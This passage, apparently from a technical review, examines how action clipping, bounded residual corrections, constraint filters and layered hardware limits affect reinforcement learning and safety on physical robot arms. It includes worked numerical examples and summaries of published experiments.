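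These contributions still average out correctly. Let $\pi(u)$ be the Gaussian density. The expected result is

$$J(\mu) = \int \pi(u)\,Q(\text{clip}(u))\,du,$$

and its derivative is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\mu} = \int \pi(u)\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,Q(\text{clip}(u))\,du.$$

The right-hand side is the average of the usual contribution, with the requested action $u$ in the fraction and the result of the executed action in $Q$. So the usual estimator is unbiased as long as the algorithm treats clipping as part of the environment, like friction or gravity. But the estimator is noisy. Among the clipped samples in the example, the fraction has a mean of 0.575 and a standard deviation of 1.59, almost three times the mean.

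Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, remove this noise. Since every sample above the limit has the same effect, their estimator gives all of them the same weight, which is the derivative of the log probability of exceeding the limit:

$$\frac{d}{d\mu}\,\ln P(u \ge 1)$$

In the example this is 0.575 for every clipped sample. Fujita and Maeda prove that the average stays the same and the variance falls. The limits may depend on the robot's state, but the random draws for the action components must be independent. The proof also assumes that each component has its own limit, so it doesn't cover a constraint filter that adjusts several joints together.

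They tested the estimator on ten simulated control tasks with 50 runs per setting. Average performance over a million training steps clearly improved on seven tasks with PPO and on four with a related algorithm, TRPO. On a simulated humanoid trained for ten million steps, performance improved by 17% with PPO and 22% with TRPO. In a simpler test problem, the estimator's advantage almost disappeared when each update averaged 100 samples. Simulators can easily supply large batches, so the noise should matter more when a physical robot has to learn from little data.

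### Where bias comes in

The update is biased if the software uses the executed action instead of the requested one in the fraction. Every clipped sample in the example then has a value of (1 - 1.5)/0.25 = -2, when the average should be +0.575. If full strength works better than the alternatives, the correct update raises the mean, but the biased one lowers it. The mistake is easy to make because a program that logs what the robot did records a 1 for every clipped sample.

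Several papers describe the bias differently. Chou, Maturana and Scherer (2017), in *Improving Stochastic Policy Gradients in Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that physical bounds on actions introduce a bias when the policy is Gaussian. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2021), in *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution*, give a formula for it. For an upper limit $h$, the bias in each state is

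$$\int_h^\infty \pi(a)\,\nabla\ln\pi(a)\,\big[Q(h) - Q(a)\big]\,da,$$

with a similar term for the lower limit. Here $\nabla$ is the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters.

The result depends on what $Q(a)$ means for an action beyond the limit. If it means the outcome when the policy requests $a$ on the actual robot, then $Q(a)$ equals $Q(h)$, because the robot executes $h$ either way, and both the bracket and the bias are zero. The formula gives a nonzero result only if $Q(a)$ describes an imaginary robot that could execute $a$. The usual estimator is a poor guide to improving that robot, but the goal is to improve the actual one. Fujita and Maeda's account is therefore correct for a clipped action, and the noise it describes is reason enough to look for alternatives.

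A reward that penalises the size of the requested action complicates this, because actions of 1.2 and 2 no longer earn the same reward. Fujita and Maeda therefore use the ordinary estimator for the immediate reward and their own for later rewards.

### Distributions that stay inside the limits

Chou and colleagues proposed replacing the Gaussian with a Beta distribution, which only produces values between 0 and 1. The software rescales these to the range from -1 to 1, so there is nothing to clip. Petrazzini and Antonelo compared Beta and Gaussian policies trained with PPO, using five training runs for each. In a simulated moon landing, the Beta policies averaged 267 points and the Gaussian ones 226. In a driving game, the Beta policies improved the success rate by 63%. The derivation above rules out clipping bias as the cause, so lower noise or different exploration is a more likely explanation.

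*Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (Liu, Teng et al., 2025) used a Beta policy to teach a Unitree Go1 to ride a skateboard. The robot succeeded in every trial on ceramic floor and carpet, and in 60% of trials on uneven ground. The same method with a Gaussian policy failed completely because it produced torques large enough to trigger the joints' protection. The researchers first screened torques in simulation to protect the hardware.

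Liu and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the supposed bias and partly to the way a Gaussian policy explores when rewards are rare. The second reason is enough to explain the failure. A Gaussian policy can widen its search by increasing its standard deviation. With a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 3 and limits of −1 and 1, 74% of its actions lie beyond the limits, so clipping turns most of them into full-strength commands that often switch direction. A Beta distribution with a single peak avoids this because, at its widest, it spreads actions evenly over the allowed range.

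Fujita and Maeda point out that a Beta policy must become almost deterministic to choose near-extreme actions most of the time. Suppose a Beta policy puts 84% of its actions above 0.95, which takes parameters of about 72 and 1. It then tries an action below 0.5 about once in a billion decisions, so it has in effect stopped exploring gentler actions. The clipped Gaussian in the example applies full strength just as often, but still tries an action below 0.5 about once in 44 decisions.

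A third option is to pass the Gaussian sample through the function tanh, which maps any number into the range from -1 to 1, as soft actor-critic does. Different samples always produce different actions, but the differences become tiny for samples far from zero. Samples of 3 and 5 produce 0.995 and 0.9999, which are effectively the same motor command. Soft actor-critic can also use a Beta policy, but its usual way of differentiating through a random draw doesn't work for the Beta distribution. *Soft Actor-Critic with Beta Policy via Implicit Reparameterization Gradients* (2024) provides a substitute.

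### Drift beyond the limits

When acting at full strength works well, each update tends to push the mean further up, even after it has passed the limit. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a limit of 1, a mean of 1.5 leaves 16% of samples inside the range, and a mean of 2.5 leaves only about one in 740. The robot then executes the same action almost every time, so the algorithm can't learn whether another would be better.

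Williams, Schlossman and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*, call this action windup, after a well-known fault in feedback controllers. A controller that adds up past errors keeps adding them while its motor is at full power, and later needs a long time to remove the excess. Similarly, if a drifting policy reaches a stage of training where the robot should press gently, its mean has to come back from 2.5, and almost no samples show that it should.

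Neither remedy above stops the drift. With the clipped-action estimator, the upward push falls from 0.575 at a mean of 1.5 to 0.009 at a mean of 2.5, but it doesn't reverse. Williams and colleagues note that tanh doesn't help either, because its input can grow without limit while its output hardly changes.

They add a penalty on the mean instead:

$$c\sum_j \max\big(|\mu_j| - 0.9,\ 0\big)^2$$

The penalty is zero for any mean between -0.9 and 0.9. A mean of 1.5 gives 0.36, which is then multiplied by $c$. The software doubles $c$ when the average violation is well above a target of 0.01 and halves it when the violation is well below. Individual samples can still reach the limit, so the robot can use its full strength. The penalty raised the average reward in a simulated space-shuttle re-entry, but Williams and colleagues didn't test it on a robot.

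### Why good policies often sit on the limits

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) show in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* that many trained policies spend most of their time at their actuation limits. The fastest way to move a cart from one place to another and stop is to accelerate as hard as possible and then brake as hard as possible, which control engineers call bang-bang control.

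The mathematical reason is short. In many machines, the action $a$ enters the equations of motion linearly, as a torque does. At each moment, the best action then maximises

$$b\,a - c(a)$$

where $b$ is the benefit of one more unit of action, given everything that will follow, and $c(a)$ is whatever the reward charges for acting. Without a charge, this is a straight line in $a$, and a straight line is highest at one end of the range. The table shows the best action between -1 and 1 for three values of $b$.

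| Cost of acting | Best action, $b$ = 0.6 | Best action, $b$ = 1.5 | Best action, $b$ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional to size, $\lvert a\rvert$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional to the square, $a^2$ | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1 |

Only the quadratic cost leads to intermediate actions. The argument also applies to position commands whose setpoint is the measured angle plus an increment, because the torque in that control law is also proportional to the action.

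Seyde and colleagues tested the idea by replacing Gaussian policies with policies that could choose only the minimum or maximum value for each part of the action. Across four algorithms and a range of simulated tasks, the restricted policies generally did as well as the originals. Most of the Gaussian policies had also learned to choose actions near the extremes. The restricted policies were no more sensitive to sensor noise or delays, perhaps because the simulated bodies smoothed out the jumps between extremes. A real gearbox also smooths these jumps, but they wear it out.

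The action limit therefore often sets the robot's normal effort as well as its maximum. If the limit allows 30 N of force and the reward favours speed, the robot may well use 30 N routinely.

Penalizing large actions reduces this tendency but can stop exploration. Seyde and colleagues rewarded a simulated cart and walking robot only for success and penalized them for acting. The Gaussian policies learned to do nothing, because standing still avoided the penalty and they hadn't yet found the reward. Policies restricted to the extremes solved the same tasks because they couldn't reduce the penalty by choosing smaller actions. On a physical robot, the engineer can introduce the penalty after the policy has started to succeed, but until then the robot has to withstand training without it.

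### Shrinking the action scale

In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers had to shrink the actions before moving their policies to a physical arm. The simulated policy could move the gripper 2 cm per decision along each axis. They cut this to 1 cm horizontally and 2 mm vertically, so that the gripper wouldn't press too hard on contact.

Clipping the actions to the smaller range degraded learning and could make training collapse. The researchers attribute this to the discontinuities that clipping introduces. Clipping probably also hurts learning by discarding information. If the policy's vertical actions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the software clips them to ±0.1, a tenth of the old range, 84% of them land on one of the two new limits. Clipping each axis by a different amount also changes the direction of the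 motion.

Multiplying every action by a smaller scale preserves their relative sizes, so an action of 0.6 still moves the gripper twice as far as one of 0.3. But an abrupt change would cut each learned vertical movement to a tenth and each horizontal one to half, so the researchers reduced the scale gradually, and only while the policy kept succeeding. They report the collapse as a practical observation and give no success rates comparing clipping with gradual shrinking.

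This schedule is the reverse of the one Smith and colleagues used, which started with small movements and allowed larger ones later. The schedules differ because one robot learned in a simulator and the other on real hardware. Wild movements in a simulator break nothing, so the simulated arm could explore in 2 cm steps and become gentle later. If its vertical steps had been 2 mm from the start, its random search in that direction would have been a hundred times slower. The four-legged robot explored on real hardware, where early mistakes risked the most damage.

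The simulated arm also trained without a limit on joint torque, because the researchers found that torque clipping distorted the relation between actions and motion. They applied the limit only on the physical robot. This is reasonable if the small action scale keeps the torques well below the limit. Otherwise, the policy is first subject to the torque limit on real hardware.

### Which action to store

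Off-policy algorithms such as soft actor-critic keep a replay buffer, a store of past observations, actions and rewards that they reuse many times. If a limit changes an action, developers have to choose whether to store the original action or the changed one.

Suppose the policy requested 1.5, the robot executed 1 and the result was worth 5 points. Storing the requested action trains the critic, the network that estimates $Q$, to value a request of 1.5 at 5, which is correct as long as the limit stays at 1. Storing the executed action trains it to value 1 at 5, which remains correct if the limit changes. But the critic then receives no data on requests beyond the limit and has to extrapolate. If 0.5 was worth 3 and 1 was worth 5, it may estimate 7 for 1.5, and the policy will drift towards requests above the limit, even though they are still worth only 5. Applying the same limit to the policy's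 actions before the critic evaluates them can prevent this.

For policy gradient methods such as PPO, the update must use the requested action, because using the executed one produces the bias described above. The method in *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2018) uses the critic's estimates to average over all the actions the policy could have chosen. The policy's update therefore involves no choice between the requested and executed actions, though the critic still has to learn from consistent records.

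Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, recommend logging both the requested action and the clipped command, along with any human interventions and the reason each attempt ended. Their planned system will learn from the action the policy requested, and must not record a clipped command as that request. They also keep the limits fixed during training, because a stored request of 1 that once meant 2 cm becomes misleading if the scale shrinks to 2 mm. The simulated arm avoided this problem because PPO discards old data. Smith and colleagues' robot used a replay buffer, but its old records remained valid because the soft penalty didn't change the physical meaning of each action.

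### Should the policy know that a limit acted?

If a limit depends only on the current observation and action, the policy can learn its effects without extra inputs. If the limit also depends on an internal state, as filters and energy tanks do, the policy's observations have to include that state.

Designers can also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a limit changes an action. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared methods that check each action against a model and change it if they can't verify that it is safe. On two benchmarks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor, every method kept the system safe, and adding a penalty for each intervention improved training. Zhang and colleagues had switched off their passivity filter during training out of concern that it would hide violations from the learning algorithm. A penalty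 partly addresses this concern, because the policy can learn to avoid the actions that trigger the filter while the filter stays on.

A penalty suits a limit that marks a danger, such as the edge of a workspace box. It suits an ordinary action bound less well, because the largest allowed action may be the best safe one. Penalising every clipped sample would teach the policy to stay well below the bound, so the robot would not use some of the speed or force that the engineer meant to allow.

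## Does learning only a bounded correction make exploration safe?

Many robots already have a controller that does most of a task. Residual reinforcement learning keeps this base controller fixed and trains a policy to add a correction to its commands. Limiting the correction's size keeps every command close to one that the base controller would have sent. Physical robots have learned useful corrections in anything from a few minutes to three hours.

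Bounding the correction prevents the wildest behaviour early in training, but it doesn't make exploration safe by itself. A small correction can add a large force when the robot is touching something, and corrections can build up over many decisions. If the base controller is about to do harm, the bounded correction can be too small to prevent it.

### One training step

The robot executes the command

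$$a = a_{\text{base}} + \alpha f$$

where $a_{\text{base}}$ is the base's command, $f$ is the output of the correction network, with each component between -1 and 1, and $\alpha$ is the bound. Suppose the bound is 2 mm and the base commands a move of 8 mm straight down. If the network outputs 0.5 for the sideways axis and 0.25 for the upward one, the gripper is told to move 1 mm sideways and 7.5 mm down.

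ResFiT, a method that Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, tested on a humanoid robot, repeats the following steps:

1. The base reads the sensors and outputs a command.
2. The correction network receives the same observation and the base's command, and outputs a correction.
3. The robot executes the sum.
4. The software stores the observation, the base's command, the sum, the reward and the next observation, along with the base's next command.
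5. The critic learns to predict the future reward of the sum. Half of its training examples come from human demonstrations.
6. The algorithm adjusts the correction network towards sums that the critic rates more highly. The base never changes.

*Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) sets the last layer of the correction network to zero before training, so that the robot starts with exactly the base's behaviour. An untrained critic's random estimates would soon push the correction away from zero for no good reason, so the critic is trained alone until its error falls below a threshold. In *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026), a physical arm learned to insert a peg in 8 minutes with a zero start and 16 minutes without it.

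Starting the correction at zero doesn't remove exploration noise. Before learning begins, Ankile and colleagues collect data by adding uniform random noise to the base's commands. If such noise spans the whole permitted range and the bound is 1 cm, the robot can be 1 cm off from its first decision.

The critic has to evaluate the sum of the base action and the correction because many modern bases are partly random. Given the same observation, a base might sometimes pass an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. A correction to the right helps when the base goes right but causes a collision when it goes left. In *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025) compared critics that saw the sum with critics that saw only the correction on a simulated lifting task. Seeing only the correction made the critic ineffective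 with a random base, but both kinds of critic worked with a deterministic one.

### From hand-written controllers to imitation

Two groups introduced the method independently. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018), Johannink, Bahl and colleagues tested a Sawyer arm on lowering a block between two standing blocks without toppling them. A hand-written controller moved the gripper to the goal, and the correction dealt with the contact. The controller alone succeeded in all 20 trials when the standing blocks were straight, but in only 2 of 20 when they were turned by up to 20 degrees. With a trained correction added, the arm had learned to nudge the turned blocks into line and succeeded in 15 of 20.

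Silver and colleagues worked in simulation, where one of their base controllers pushed a block off the table because the block was more slippery than the controller's designer had assumed. The learned correction made the block stop on target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019) applied the method to a simple controller whose commands are proportional to the distance from the goal, partly to reduce unsafe exploration.

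Later researchers replaced the hand-written base with a network that imitates human demonstrations. Such a network may perform most of a task well but lack precision at the end, and it is often hard to improve directly with reinforcement learning because of its size or design. ResiP, the method in *From Imitation to Refinement* (2024), adds a correction to each action in the chunk that the base predicts. It trains the correction in simulation, then trains a separate policy for the physical robot to copy the corrected behavior, so random exploration never happens on hardware.

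*Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2024) limits both the size and the frequency of the corrections. At each decision, the robot adds the correction to the base's command with probability $\epsilon$, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training. Success rose to nearly 100% on most of eight simulated tasks, which included inserting a peg with 3 mm of clearance. A correction without either restriction didn't improve the base enough.

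Dodeja and colleagues at first apply the correction only in states where the base policy's uncertainty is high. They measure uncertainty by the distance from the current state to the nearest one in the base policy's training data, or by the disagreement between several versions of the policy. They lower the threshold for applying the correction to zero during training, so it eventually acts in every state.

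The table shows results from the three groups that trained their corrections on a physical robot. Res-HIL trained each base policy on 20 demonstrations, while ResFiT used about 1,000 for the ball task and 900 for the package task.

| Method | Task and robot | Practice on the robot | Success of the base | Success with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johannink and colleagues | Inserting a block between turned blocks, Sawyer arm | About 3 hours | 10% | 75% |
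| ResFiT | Putting a woolly ball in a box, humanoid | 15 minutes | 14% | 64% |
| ResFiT | Handing a package from one hand to the other, humanoid | 76 minutes | 23% | 64% |
| Res-HIL | Inserting a peg, easy version, UR5 arm | Up to 20 minutes | 36% | 100% |
| Res-HIL | Inserting a peg, hard version, UR5 arm | Up to 45 minutes | 28% | 96% |
| Res-HIL | Fitting a vent lid, UR5 arm | Up to 45 minutes | 44% | 100% |
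| Res-HIL | Routing and plugging in a cable, two cameras, UR5 arm | Up to 45 minutes | 46% | 88% |
| Res-HIL | The same cable task, three cameras, UR5 arm | Up to 45 minutes | 70% | 100% |

### Evidence that the base restrains exploration

These success rates don't measure how often robots collided or triggered safety stops. The evidence on safety is mostly descriptive. Johannink and colleagues report that a policy learning without a base explored a wider set of states, which could be dangerous on hardware. Ankile and colleagues describe the base as an implicit safety constraint, because policies trained without it became faster but too aggressive for a physical robot. Their humanoid also had software that prevented it from hitting itself and safety limits based on force sensors in its wrists.

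In Res-HIL, an operator could take over the arm at any time and was instructed to do so when its motion was likely to cause failure or damage, so some of the protection during training came from the operator. The share of time under human control fell towards zero as the policy improved on the easy peg task, but the operator had to help for longer on the hard version. The method also has no stated hard bound on the correction, only a penalty on its squared size.

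The vent task is the clearest example of a base preventing harmful behaviour. The robot has to insert one edge of the lid before the other, because pushing the lid straight through the opening could damage the parts. HIL-SERL, which learns the whole task without a base, got the lid in every time but pushed it straight through in 16% of the final trials. Res-HIL always inserted the edges in the right order, but it took 6 seconds per lid, three times as long as HIL-SERL.

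### A correction can ruin a good base

Adding a correction can also make a robot less reliable, particularly on precise tasks. Dodeja and colleagues found that an ordinary residual policy's success rate fell to 0% soon after training began on a simulated task with camera images, though it later recovered. Their own method also did worse at first on several tasks, while it was exploring corrections.

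Iavorskaia and colleagues ran a simple combination of residual learning and human intervention on physical hardware. It lacked the zero start, the penalty for behaviour that led to an intervention, and the training step that copies the person's corrections. At the end of training, it did worse than its base on all five tasks. For example, success on the cable task with two cameras fell from 46% to zero.

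ResFiT also did badly in their tests, with 4% success on the easy peg and none on the other tasks. It started from 100 demonstrations, yet an imitation policy trained on the same number succeeded in 60% to 92% of trials without any correction. The short training time and the precision of the tasks may explain why ResFiT did so much worse here than on the humanoid. This matters for safety because a peg that misses its hole may press on the rim. A base policy that works well on its own doesn't guarantee gentle behaviour once a correction starts exploring around it.

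### Small corrections with large effects

The bound keeps the command within $\alpha$ of the base's along each axis. Exploration is safe only if every command in that range is safe in every state the robot can reach. Testing the base alone can't establish this, because corrections take the robot into states that the base would not have visited. Similarly, Johannink and colleagues have to leave the learned correction out of the calculation to show that their base keeps the arm's motion stable.

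In contact, a correction of 1 cm into a table adds 20 N at a stiffness of 2,000 N/m. If the base command already produces 10 N, the total is 30 N. The correction bound limits only the force the policy adds. Clipping the setpoint in the fast loop, as *SERL* does, would limit the force from both commands combined.

Corrections can also add up over time if the base commands displacements. Res-HIL's arm receives displacements seven times a second. At that rate, a constant 1 cm correction would make an arm drift 7 cm every second unless the base steered it back. If the base commands absolute positions instead, a 1 cm correction can move the setpoint at most 1 cm from the base's target, however long it lasts.

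A proportional controller does steer back, but only partly. Suppose it commands a displacement of $-k e$ at each decision, where $e$ is the distance from its target, and the policy adds a constant correction $c$. The arm settles where the two cancel:

$$e = \frac{c}{k}$$

With a gain $k$ of 0.2, a constant 1 cm correction holds the arm 5 cm from the target. The controller in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* has gains of 1 for the horizontal axes and 0.3 for the vertical one, so the same constant correction would displace the gripper 3.3 times as far vertically as horizontally.

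### A base that fights the correction

Many industrial controllers also have integral action, which adds up past errors and pushes harder the longer an error lasts. This removes small permanent errors caused by friction or weight. But the controller responds to a deliberate correction the same way it responds to friction, so it gradually cancels the correction.

If the proportional controller with $k = 0.2$ also subtracts 2% of the accumulated error at each decision, a constant correction of 1 cm per decision first moves the arm 3.3 cm from the target. At ten decisions a second, the arm is back within about a millimetre of the target after about four seconds, because the integral term has grown to 1 cm per decision in the opposite direction.

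If the policy then stops correcting, the stored integral term remains and moves the arm 3.3 cm to the other side. If the policy reverses its correction, the correction and the integral term push the same way and the arm swings 6.6 cm, although no correction exceeded 1 cm. As with filters and energy tanks, the policy's observations should include this stored error. A designer can also avoid the problem by switching off the integral action during learning, or by shifting the base's target along with the correction so that the controller does not treat the correction as an error.

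### When the base is wrong by more than the bound

A correction can compensate for a faulty base if the fault is small enough. Johannink and colleagues added a constant error to their controller's commands, and the correction learned to cancel it both in simulation and on the physical arm. In general, the robot can execute the best command $a^*$ only if

$$|a^* - a_{\text{base}}| \le \alpha$$

along every axis. Suppose a camera error makes the base aim 3 cm to the left of a hole, and the bound is 1 cm. If the base commands absolute positions, the peg can get no closer than 2 cm, and more training won't help.

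The same limit can also prevent the policy from correcting a dangerous error in the base. Suppose the base's estimate of the table height is 4 cm too low. With a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, it presses with 80 N, and a full upward correction of 1 cm reduces the force only to 60 N. If the base instead commands downward displacements of 2 cm, a full correction halves the speed of the descent but can't stop it. Human operators and independent force limits can still intervene because the correction bound doesn't apply to them.

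Uncertainty estimates don't solve this problem either. Dodeja and colleagues assume that a confident base is usually right. That assumption failed in two simulated kitchen tasks, where the base had learned from undirected demonstrations that didn't always solve the task. Their method didn't improve on the base there when it measured uncertainty by distance to the training data, but it did when it measured disagreement between several bases. The method also concentrates exploration in unfamiliar states, which speeds up learning. On a physical robot, though, those may be the states where nobody has checked whether a random correction is safe.

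### Choosing the bound

Researchers usually choose the bound to speed up learning. Yuan and colleagues set it close to the size of the actions in the demonstrations and then make small adjustments. If the demonstrations contain moves of 1 cm per decision, the correction can cancel such a move or double it. That is a large range for something meant to be a refinement, and the rule doesn't account for stiffness or contact force.

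They also varied the bound on two simulated tasks. A bound that was too small could lower the final success rate, because the policy couldn't make the corrections it needed, and one that was too large made learning take more practice. Final success rates were similar for bounds from 0.1 to 0.5 when pushing a chair and from 0.03 to 0.1 when stacking cubes. An engineer can therefore often choose a bound at the lower end of the workable range without losing final performance, though training may take longer. The workable range depends on the task, so a bound that suits pushing a chair may be too large for stacking cubes.

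Raising the frequency of corrections gradually also helps. When the frequency rose too quickly, the policy could fail completely, while a slow rise only made training longer. The schedule makes a harmful correction less likely at any given decision early in training, but it doesn't change the largest possible correction. By the end, only the bound and the policy's training limit harmful corrections.

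To choose the bound for safety, an engineer would start from the force that the parts can tolerate. If a correction may add no more than 5 N and the stiffness is 2,000 N/m, the bound is 5 N / 2,000 N/m = 2.5 mm from the base's absolute target. If the hole can be 4 mm from that target, this bound makes the task impossible, and the engineer has to improve the base, soften the spring or allow more force. At 1,000 N/m, the same 5 N allows a correction of 5 mm, which is enough to reach the hole.

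A tight bound also limits what the robot can discover. Ankile and colleagues note that their method stays near the base's behaviour and can't find a fundamentally different strategy. They suggest training a new base to copy the improved robot, then learning further corrections from there. Each new base would need its own safety check, because a series of small corrections could move the robot far from the behaviour the engineers originally tested.

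### Adding a filter after the correction

A constraint filter can check the sum of the base controller's command and the learned correction. In *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) tested one on a simulated Franka arm carrying up to 5 kg. The base was a computed-torque controller, which uses an exact model of the arm to calculate the torque for a desired motion. They trained a network to represent a Lyapunov function, whose value is zero when the arm follows its path perfectly and positive otherwise. The filter adjusted any torque that didn't make this value shrink fast enough.

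| Controller | Error in following the path | Commands the filter changed | Size of the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base alone | 0.162 rad | – | – |
| With correction, trained from scratch | 0.165 rad | 36% | 1.2 Nm |
| With correction, training resumed from a checkpoint | 0.178 rad | 71% | 2.6 Nm |

The filter changed about 70% of commands in all the resumed runs, even though the corrections were tiny compared with the arm's 87 Nm limit. Bounding the correction therefore doesn't ensure that the total command satisfies a stability condition, which is a reason to check the total command separately.

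But the 70% isn't a rate of dangerous commands. Cirrincione and Fagiolini explain that the learned function had adapted to the policy that produced its training data, and the filter then resisted any departure from that policy. Training from scratch halved the rate. The figure also doesn't show how often the filter would have intervened on the base's torque alone. And because the base had an exact model, a correction could improve little, so the experiment provides little evidence about arms with unknown friction or loads.

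The filter can create a danger of its own. It changes the torque by

$$\frac{\max(0,\ b^T\tau - c)}{\lVert b\rVert}$$

where $\tau$ is the proposed torque, $b$ describes how strongly torque affects the Lyapunov function, and $c$ is the largest value of $b^T\tau$ that the condition allows. When $b$ is close to zero, torque hardly affects the function, and the filter compensates with an enormous change. If the condition is exceeded by 0.1, the change is 1 Nm when $b$ has a size of 0.1, and 100 Nm when it has a size of 0.001.

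This probably contributed to a failure on a simulated two-joint arm whose corrections were limited to 10 Nm. Without a payload, the average error rose from 0.50 radians with the base alone to 22.1 radians with the correction and filter. Switching the filter off when $b$ was very small reduced the instability but didn't remove it, so the policy probably contributed too. The correction bound doesn't limit the torque the filter adds, so a system like this needs a torque limit after the filter.

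A follow-up paper, *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026), describes the 70% rate as a problem of scaling to arms with many joints. Its new policy adjusts the base controller's gains instead of adding torque. On a two-joint arm, the policy worked well when the effects of friction faded quickly, but when they lasted longest, four of ten training runs diverged or produced a policy that no longer adapted to the payload.

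Schaffer and colleagues plan to bound the correction on an industrial arm in physical units, add it to the command of a large imitation policy, and pass the sum through a fixed layer of constraints. At first, the correction will affect only the arm's motion, and the imitation policy alone will control the gripper. This keeps a random correction from opening the gripper and dropping a part, which no bound on the arm's motion would prevent.

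## At which layer should a limit be enforced?

A limit can catch only mistakes made before it in the chain from policy to motor. Clipping the policy's actions, for example, won't correct a torque that the controller later miscalculates. Limits close to the motor catch more kinds of fault, but they are set with less information about the task. A motor's torque limit is the same whether the arm is pressing on a steel table or a circuit board.

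A learning robot therefore needs limits at several layers, with tight, task-specific ones near the policy and looser ones further down. The lower layers can also protect less than their certification would lead one to expect. The Franka Research 3 accepts commands from a research program only while its certified speed and position monitoring is inactive. Universal Robots' arms have a certified force limit, but its tolerance alone exceeds the force that some delicate parts can withstand.

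### Four layers

The software wrapper in the table is the code that scales, clips and filters the policy's actions before the controller receives them.

| Layer | What it can measure | How fast it reacts | Who can change it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software wrapper | Requested actions, camera images, progress on the task | Once per decision, often every 100 ms | Anyone who edits the training code | A crash, an old camera image, a bug |
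| Real-time controller | Joint angles and speeds, measured or estimated forces | About every millisecond | Anyone who edits the controller | A bug, a wrong model of the arm, a bad sensor, lost network messages |
| Firmware or safety controller | Joint sensors, emergency stops, gate switches | From milliseconds to half a second, plus the time to stop | The manufacturer, or a designated person for some settings | Wrong settings, an undeclared tool, functions that are switched off |
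| Mechanical and electrical hardware | Nothing, or only motor current | Immediately on contact, or within a millisecond for electronic current limits | Someone who replaces a part or reprograms the motor drive | Wear, a badly chosen part, gravity after a power cut |

If a programmer passes an angle in degrees to a function that expects radians, every command is 57 times too large. A clip that uses the same wrong unit lets the command through, but a speed limit in the firmware still catches it.

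Access rules also make the lower layers harder to change by accident. According to Franka Robotics' *Operating Manual Franka Research 3* (2025), only a user with the safety operator role can edit the arm's safety rules, and that user must validate changes before they take effect. An administrator can create the role but can't edit the rules. By contrast, any research program can set the estimated force at which the arm's ordinary collision detection stops it. One of the company's example programs sets this force to 20 N along each axis.

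### How far the robot moves before a limit acts

A robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels 5 cm between checks if a limit is checked 10 times a second, and 0.5 mm if it is checked 1,000 times a second. If the robot's setpoint is moving into a table at that speed and the virtual spring has a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, the force can grow by 100 N between checks at the lower rate, but only 1 N at the higher rate.

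The robot then needs 1.4 cm to brake from 0.5 m/s at a deceleration of 9 m/s². The total stopping distance is up to 6.4 cm with the slow checks and about 1.4 cm with the fast ones. Checking 10,000 times a second would save less than half a millimetre more.

Even the fast layer can do little about an impact that has already begun. If an effective mass of 3 kg hits a surface with a stiffness of 50,000 N/m at 0.5 m/s, the force peaks at about 194 N after 12 milliseconds. A wrapper that runs ten times a second will usually make its next check after the peak. A controller that runs 1,000 times a second has twelve cycles before the peak, but braking the mass at 9 m/s² reduces the force by only 27 N. A larger reduction requires a lower speed before contact or softer surfaces.

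A certified function can also be slower than an uncertified one. Universal Robots' arms can switch to a second, stricter set of limits when a sensor detects a person nearby. The company's *Safety Functions Table* allows 500 milliseconds for the switch after the external signal arrives, and an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels up to 25 cm in that time.

Designers can easily overlook part of the delay before a robot stops. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (Oh, Jung and Kim, 2025) describes a Doosan arm that assembles a wooden-block puzzle and has four kinds of emergency stop, one of them a spoken command. The paper gives a reaction time of 100 milliseconds for all four. But the software sends speech to the recogniser in one-second chunks, so the arm can take more than a second to react to a spoken stop. At 0.5 m/s, it would travel more than 50 cm in that time. With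 the paper's deceleration limit of 2 m/s², it would then need another 6 cm to stop.

### Franka Research 3: aborts and the rate limiter

Research software controls this arm through the Franka Control Interface, which accepts a new command every millisecond. Franka Robotics divides the requirements for these commands into recommended and necessary conditions. The robot adjusts the motion and continues if a command breaks a recommended condition, but aborts the motion at once if it breaks a necessary one.

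The necessary conditions for joint positions and velocities cover position, speed, acceleration and jerk. The four joints nearest the base may turn at up to 2.62 rad/s, and the other three have speed limits of 4.18 to 5.26 rad/s. All seven have an acceleration limit of 10 rad/s².

A policy can break these conditions with a modest action. Suppose it outputs a displacement of 0.034 radians, the full-strength action in Sangwan and Zhang's simulated arm, and the program sends the new angle as a single position command. The arm would have to cover 0.034 radians in one millisecond, or 34 rad/s, which is 13 times the speed limit, so it aborts. Spreading the motion evenly over the fifteenth of a second between decisions lowers the speed to 0.51 rad/s, but starting suddenly at that speed still breaks the acceleration limit. Starting and ending at rest, the arm needs at least 0.117 seconds to make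 the move within its limits, almost two decision intervals.

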